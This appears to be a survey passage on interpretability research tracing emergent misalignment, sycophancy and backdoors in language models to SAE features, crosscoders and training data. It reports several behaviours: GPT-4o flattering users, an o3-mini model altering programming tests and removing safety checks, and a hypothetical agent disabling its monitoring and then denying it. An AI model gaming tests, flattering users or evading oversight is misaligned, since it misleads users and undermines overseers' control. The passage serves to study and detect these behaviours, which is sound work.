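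Restoring a feature can repair a model even if losing that feature was not enough to cause the fault. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. The one that fell furthest is normally most active at the start of the assistant's turn. Raising its activity in the misaligned models cut their misalignment to below 1%, more than any other feature did. But for many of the features that repaired misaligned models, lowering the feature in the original model did little harm, so losing one of them was probably not enough to cause the misalignment.

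Ranking features by how much their activity changed can also miss important ones, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They multiply a feature's activity above its average by the slope of the output with respect to that activity, much as edge attribution patching does for connections. Suppose feature A is 10 units above its average and each unit adds 0.01 to the score of a harmful answer, while feature B is 1 unit above its average and each unit adds 0.5. A contributes 0.1 and B contributes 0.5, so B ranks first despite its smaller change.

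They applied this to 35 pairs of harmful and harmless answers from a model trained on wrong health advice. Their top 100 features included more that could raise or lower misalignment than the top 100 ranked by change in activity. The strongest was a "provocative" feature, most active on heated political writing. Raising it increased misalignment by 53%. The feature an analyst names as the cause can therefore depend on how they shortlist features.

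### Replications and challenges in 2026

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models. They fine-tuned each model on wrong advice about medicine, law or security, and a matched copy on correct advice. Between 17% and 35% of answers were misaligned after training on wrong advice, compared with at most 0.42% in the matched copies. They then chose 126 features whose activity had changed greatly and whose descriptions suggested deception, sarcasm or similar traits. When they raised the activity of each feature in turn, 25 produced misaligned but coherent answers.

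| Model | Highest misalignment after fine-tuning | Highest misalignment from raising one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27% | 16% |

As a control, the team steered three of the models with 50 features each, drawn at random from the 200 whose activity had changed most. These produced misalignment of 0.06% to 0.20% on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. Strong changes to the activations therefore do not always make a model malicious.

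But Vetter and colleagues chose the features by their descriptions, and a feature that is active on villains' speech might produce villainous answers whether or not the training had affected it. A stricter control would steer with features that have similar descriptions but that the fine-tuning had not affected. If these produced villainous answers just as well, the steering results would show what the features represent rather than what the training changed.

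Steering can also overstate a feature's contribution if it changes the feature more than fine-tuning did. If fine-tuning raises a feature's activity by 2 units and steering adds 20, steering could make most answers malicious even if the original 2 units did almost nothing. In these four models, the size of the rise during fine-tuning did not predict the effect of steering. To measure a feature's contribution, researchers could set its activity in the misaligned model to its level in the matched copy on the same text, leave everything else unchanged, and see how much misalignment remained.

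Vetter and colleagues also found that a feature's activity can rise without the behaviour appearing. They searched a million web pages for those that most activated each of 23 features, then fine-tuned the models on these pages. The feature's activity rose in 21 of the 23 cases, but training on human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment. Even after the team turned pages into questions and answers, the misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6%, and the higher rates came with many incoherent answers. When another model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the rate reached 10.4% in Gemma 3. Pairs based on random pages had less effect, so the feature's content mattered as well as the form of the text.

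*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. The paper proposes training a model on harmful data while keeping its original in-character answers to questionnaires unchanged. If the assistant still became malicious, that would mean a shift towards harmful characters can occur without this wider damage.

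The training record can also be misleading if it omits a change that matters. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned the model Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Just 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the team matched their lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. A log entry reading "good advice added" would have been correct but would have omitted the change in answer length.

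Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. The turn appeared in the first phase but not in the later two. This result is a good reason to check the lengths of the answers in OpenAI's retraining experiment, where about 120 examples of secure code restored a misaligned GPT-4o. It is not direct evidence against the toxic persona explanation, because Rao and colleagues did not examine SAE features.

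### Traces of narrow training

The simplest way to compare two versions of a model is to run both on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this for 33 narrowly fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Some were trained on false facts or bad advice, six were trained to hide a word in a guessing game, and one was trained to express a love of cats.

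The team used 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated the average into words and added it to the activations while the model was writing. For the cat-loving model, the translation gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the average added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista by mentioning a "cozy cat coffee".

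An AI agent that saw these results and could send the model five prompts identified at least the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 prompts but without the results did so in 39%. The first agent identified the details well in 30% of cases, and the second in 1%.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about cake can reduce its error by representing cake all the time, even on unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's values. This made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning text and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Replacing other, randomly chosen differences had little effect in most cases. The replacement test is better evidence about the training than steering alone, because it returns the activations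 to their earlier level instead of pushing them to a new one.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker, and one ordinary document for every ten narrow ones was enough to reduce them significantly. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for finding only the broad subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces almost vanished with the smallest amount of ordinary text, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so some of the decline may reflect weaker learning. The other two models showed much less of this trade-off.

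Chat training, which turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, left little or no trace of this kind. A method that easily detects narrow fine-tuning may therefore find nothing after an ordinary update. Even when the method works, it may identify only the subject of the training data. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments", which does not explain why the model also became malicious on other topics.

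### False differences in crosscoders

An average difference combines all the changes from training into one pattern. A crosscoder tries to separate them. It is an SAE for two models at once, in which each feature has one activity, f, and two patterns, d. Leaving out constants and errors, for an original model and its chat version,

$$h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

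where h stands for a model's activations. If a feature's base pattern is zero and its chat pattern is not, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that this can be wrong for two reasons.

The original training method penalizes each feature by its activity times the total length of its two patterns. Suppose a feature with an activity of 1 contributes 0.4 to the base model and 3 to the chat model, and training minimizes the squared error plus this penalty. Representing the 0.4 in full adds 0.4 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds 0.4², or 0.16, to the error. Training therefore sets the base pattern to zero. In the chat model, leaving out the contribution would add 9 to the error, so training keeps that pattern. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model,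 although the base model also uses it.

The other error is to split a feature that both models use equally into two features, one for each model. A shared feature with two patterns of length 1 has a penalty of 2. Two separate features have penalties of 1 each, so the total is the same. As with rotational ambiguity, neither the fit nor the penalty favours the true description. The team found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, whose patterns pointed in exactly the same direction.

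The original crosscoder method, applied to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, returned 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them also helped to explain the base model's activations. The method penalizes the size of each feature's patterns, which can shrink a shared feature's base-model pattern to zero or split the feature into two. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active features instead, largely avoided both errors. Under this limit, a pattern can be small without becoming zero, and splitting a feature uses up one more of the allowed active features.

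The team also tested which features affected the model's behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how closely its predictions matched those of the complete chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most exclusive to the chat model closed 50% of the gap in predictions near the start of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. With the original method, ranking features by how exclusive they looked did not identify the important ones. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoders could not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the gap as all the learned features combined.

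Crosscoders can also miss real differences between models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that training favours shared features because they reduce the error for both models at once. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), an SAE trained directly on the activation differences was better at finding a planted backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) than a crosscoder with the original penalty. If the backdoor made up 10% of the difference between the models but only 1% of their combined activations, its signal would be ten times clearer in the difference.

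*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a crosscoder that reserves some features for such differences. The crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten fine-tuned models tested, compared with six for an earlier design and at most five for BatchTopK. The researchers confirmed the features by steering. All ten models were narrowly fine-tuned, though, so the method could do worse after an ordinary update.

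### Published incidents in deployed models

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April 2025, changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The cause is much less certain in this account. The update changed the model's use of feedback, memory and recent data, among other things, and included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A pollution analyst would have similar trouble separating the effects of several plants that started up on the same morning. Testing the three named changes alone and in every combination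 would require eight versions of the model, including one with none of them.

Restoring the earlier model does not help to identify a component either, because OpenAI returned every component to its earlier state, including those that had nothing to do with flattery. When a power plant closes, by contrast, researchers can see how the rest of the system behaves without it.

OpenAI does not name an internal component in its account. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied similar behaviour in a model that sometimes inappropriately endorsed a simulated user's beliefs. Their method again ranked the provocative feature first, and raising it increased this behaviour by 40%. But they do not connect their model to the April update or explain what training produced the behaviour, so their result does not test an attribution against that incident.

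Such a test would need access to both versions and to copies trained without the new reward. Before testing, an analyst would name a feature and predict how much lowering its activation would reduce flattery in the April version. A difference in a feature between the versions would be weak evidence on its own, because many of the millions of features will differ by coincidence, just as some incident reports in Houston would match air samples by chance.

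The cause is clearer for a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family, which learned to cheat on programming tests because its automated grader did not detect when the model altered them. By the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader almost never tried to. Wang and colleagues found that the cheating model also sabotaged oversight more often, for example by removing safety checks. However, their preliminary search for features used a copy of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on examples of cheating, so that search is closer to a test on a planted event.

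A report can also describe a behaviour without identifying its cause. Suppose a developer discloses that one of its AI agents switched off its monitoring software and then denied doing so, but cannot explain why. An analyst could use the report to choose what to investigate, but not to check whether an explanation of the behaviour was correct.

### Training runs with a complete record

The Pythia family of open language models comes with copies of each model saved throughout training, called checkpoints, and the exact order of the training data. The checkpoints are like a monitor's readings over time, and the data order is like a complete emissions log. But a model keeps much of what it learned from a text after training moves on to other texts, whereas air clears after a plant shuts down. Unlike pollution scientists, model researchers can also return to a checkpoint and repeat the training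 with one change.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used this record to study induction heads, the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated "Ana" with "Ruiz". They estimated how much each training text z had helped a head to develop:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta f$$

Here θ stands for the head's weights, L is the model's error on the text, f measures how well the head performs its task, and H adjusts for the curvature of the error as the weights change. Suppose a text pushes two weights by 0.2 and −0.1, and the head's score f rises by 3 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second. Without the curvature adjustment, the text's influence is 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.5.

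The team then retrained four models with 14 to 160 million weights over the period when the heads appeared, keeping the original data order and random seeds. Removing the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' appearance, and repeating those texts made the heads appear sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts had no such effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless characters.

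The heads eventually reached similar strength in all the runs. They still developed to some extent when the team ignored 95% of the texts during part of training. The influential texts therefore affected how quickly the heads formed, but none was the sole cause.

Matching dates would have failed here because the heads appeared abruptly, while the influential texts were spread evenly throughout training. An analyst who searched the log around the time the heads appeared would have found nothing unusual. Texts from much earlier or later in the run also worked when the team moved them into that period.

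Chen and colleagues also used the experiment to test a component attribution, the claim that induction heads give models their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by comparing the error on the 500th token with the average error on the first 50. The ability improved when they strengthened the heads by changing the data, and worsened when they suppressed the heads.

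Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence, but it is good evidence only that the data affected both the induction heads and the ability to use earlier text. Repetitive text could have strengthened the heads and separately taught other components to use earlier text, and they acknowledge that hidden causes of this kind remain possible. They could check this by disabling the induction heads in the original and altered runs. If the difference in ability then disappeared, the case for the heads would be much stronger, although other components might still compensate for their loss.

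*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows features instead of heads, using crosscoders trained on checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The relative effect of one feature, which responds to words for a woman, was 0.55 after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.10 after 4 billion and 0.34 after 286 billion. These measurements show when a feature matters, but not which texts changed it. Some apparent changes could also be false differences like those in the comparison of base and chat models.

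The retrained Pythia models could also test whether a method identifies the right attention heads. Researchers can find the heads that the altered data affected most by directly measuring how well each head copies repeated sequences. They could then give analysts one checkpoint from the original run and one from the altered run, without revealing the change, and ask them which heads it affected most. Repeating the test with other changes to the data would show how often analysts named induction heads because these are the best-known heads.
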